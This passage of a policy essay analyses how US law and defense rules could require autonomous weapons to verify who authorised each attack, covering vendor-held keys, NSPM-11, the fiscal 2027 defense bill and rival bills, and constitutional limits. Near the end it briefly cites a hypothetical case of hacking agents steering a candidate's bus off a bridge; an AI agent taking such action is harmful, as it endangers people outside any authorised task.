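A manufacturer could run the check as a service, issuing officers' keys and approving each order through its own servers. This has some appeal as a restraint on government, because the company's engineers are outside the chain of command, so no general can order them to sign an order. But a battalion could be unable to fire if the company refused to renew a certificate, went bankrupt or lost power. An intruder in the company's network might also gain access to every weapon it had sold.

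NSPM-11's rule against suppliers that can disable military AI seems to forbid this arrangement. The rule covers the capability itself, so a manufacturer couldn't comply just by promising never to refuse an order. It also covers the capability to "materially modify" a system, which affects software updates. A company that could install an update by itself could remove the check or add a hidden key, so the launcher should accept only updates that a government office has also signed.

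A check held by the government doesn't conflict with that rule, since a government office is not a commercial entity. The department would still need to choose an office, and each obvious candidate has a drawback. A military service knows its launchers but has an interest in their firing. The combatant commands know who may attack which targets, but the check is meant to keep those commands within their limits. The National Security Agency has long made military codes and keys, including those for nuclear weapons, but it is part of the Defense Department and its director answers to the Secretary.

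Dividing the work would be safer. The agency could make the keys, commanders could sign the grants, and an inspector general could have direct access to the launchers' records. The department could build on the digital certificates already in officers' identity cards, although these establish only who an officer is, not which attacks the officer may order. The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command should probably not hold the keys at the top of the chain, because it may both buy and use autonomous weapons.

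In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission but allowed the President to direct their transfer to the armed forces, so civilian custody lasted only as long as presidents accepted it. Truman began the transfers in 1951, and by the late 1960s the military held nearly all of the stockpile.

### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons on 10 June 2026, as part of its defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the rules would write into law both senior review and the duty to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment. They would also require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Bloomberg Tax's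 *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the bill essentially bans lethal force by AI or autonomous technology without that human judgment.

Under the committee's text, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control in an emergency. Weapons must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The department would have to set up a repository of failures and near misses, and no AI could decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

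None of this clearly requires a weapon to verify authority. The records would show why a munition attacked a particular tank but might not show who permitted the attack. The committee's strongest basis for requiring verification is its demand that weapons operate in compliance with the rules of engagement. A launcher that lets a captain make a decision those rules reserve for his superior arguably doesn't comply. A Pentagon lawyer would reply that the captain, not the launcher, broke the rules. Adding "and the authority for each engagement" to the clause on records would at least require a record of who authorized each attack.

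Bills from individual members come closer in places.

| Proposal | What it asks of people | What the weapon need not check |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text | Commanders and operators exercise ultimate responsibility | Whether they had authority over the attack |
| Gillibrand bill | Designated decision-makers have documented authority and can override the system | Whether the document covers this order |
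| Schiff bill | A designated commander is accountable for each engagement | Whether the order came from that commander |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs bill | A person oversees or approves intentional lethal force | Whether that person was entitled to approve it |

The Gillibrand bill's "documented authority", described in Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026), comes closest of these to a signed grant, but a paper memo kept on file might satisfy it. According to The Debrief's *We must act now*, Senator Adam Schiff's bill gives the designated commander "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

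The bipartisan House bill would require a different kind of verification. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that commanders would have to confirm AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years, with an exemption for missile defense. That could reveal that a target labeled as a barracks is actually a school, but it wouldn't detect an officer attacking a real barracks without permission.

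The committee's language mostly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo saying the Coons-Reed bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". An authorization check shouldn't expire when a system reaches that threshold, because even a perfectly reliable munition will carry out an unauthorized order.

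The committee considered its bill in closed session, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* notes, so the public has no transcript of its reasons for choosing this wording. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a vote to begin debate on the bill in the full Senate failed 50–46 on 14 July. Eight days later, the House passed its own version 216–212. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* says the House version separately mandates updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons.

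Staff from the two committees have been negotiating a final text. On 4 December, people familiar with the talks expected its release within days, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Until the text is released, nobody outside the talks can be sure that the autonomous-weapons rules have survived. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Work would then start again under Democratic majorities, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee, so Congress might consider his language again.

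### What Congress could impose on a President

Congress has already mentioned verified authority in law once, in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Those safeguards include "the validation of communications from command authorities" and the principle that carrying out a President's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The section is a statement of policy and sets no test or penalty. It also protects a check that already exists, which is much easier than getting the department to build one.

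Congress could pass a stronger law that bars spending to field an autonomous weapon until the Secretary certifies that the weapon rejects unauthorized orders. The law could also require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to send the evidence to the committees. Knowingly spending money that Congress has withheld can be a crime, though prosecutions are almost unknown. The testing office would need enough staff, but the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

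The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, which opponents of any such law would cite, but it also gives Congress power to raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the armed forces. Congress has long used that power to restrict weapons. In the 1980s, for example, it barred the Air Force from testing an anti-satellite missile against objects in space. A rule about the equipment in a launcher looks much like that restriction.

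Courts have also enforced limits on how presidents use force. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), a navy captain followed presidential instructions to seize ships sailing to or from French ports, although Congress had authorized only the seizure of ships sailing *to* them. The Supreme Court held him liable for damages. In the steel seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Neither case settles whether Congress can control a particular attack in wartime. A future President might also sign the law but declare that he won't treat parts of it as binding.

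The constitutional objection is weakest against a check on subordinates. If a combatant commander reserves the authority to order attacks near a border, and the launcher blocks any he hasn't authorized, the President's control over the military increases. Congress could let the President change anyone's authority, or the chain of command itself, with a signed order that leaves a record.

A law requiring a judge or a congressional leader to approve the President's attacks would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, but it is the version that could restrain a lawless President. As a middle option, Congress might require the signatures of two Senate-confirmed officials. The President could still dismiss them, but he would have to do it before the attack, and probably in public.

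### Weapons that the rule would miss

Even a well-drafted law could leave out most of the weapons that matter if it borrowed the directive's categories. A captain can exceed his authority with a semi-autonomous missile or a howitzer. The law might still begin with autonomous weapons, because a howitzer has a crew who may refuse, while one officer might launch a hundred autonomous munitions alone. But one operator could also approve a hundred targets for semi-autonomous drones, so the amount of force one person can direct might be a better trigger for the check than autonomy.

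The requirement would not cover targeting software on a headquarters server unless Congress extended it to any system that can send an attack order to a weapon. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so the hypothetical hacking agents that steered a candidate's bus off a bridge would need a separate rule.

If Congress codified the existing review without changing it, the Deputy Secretary's power to waive it might also become law. A statute could instead let him postpone the paperwork in an emergency but not disable the check, or it could make each waiver expire after 90 days. Soldiers who are cut off and under attack would still need a way to fire, but they could usually fire by hand.

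Weapons already in service would be the most expensive to change, and the slow installation of nuclear locks suggests that the work could take many years. The department could add the check to launchers instead of individual munitions, starting with the longest-range weapons, and keep autonomous modes disabled on the rest until they have it too. Adding the check shouldn't require a new senior review, since it wouldn't take a weapon outside the scope of its approval, but the directive doesn't make this explicit. The department ought to settle that in writing, because a program office might otherwise leave an old launcher without the check to avoid getting six more signatures.
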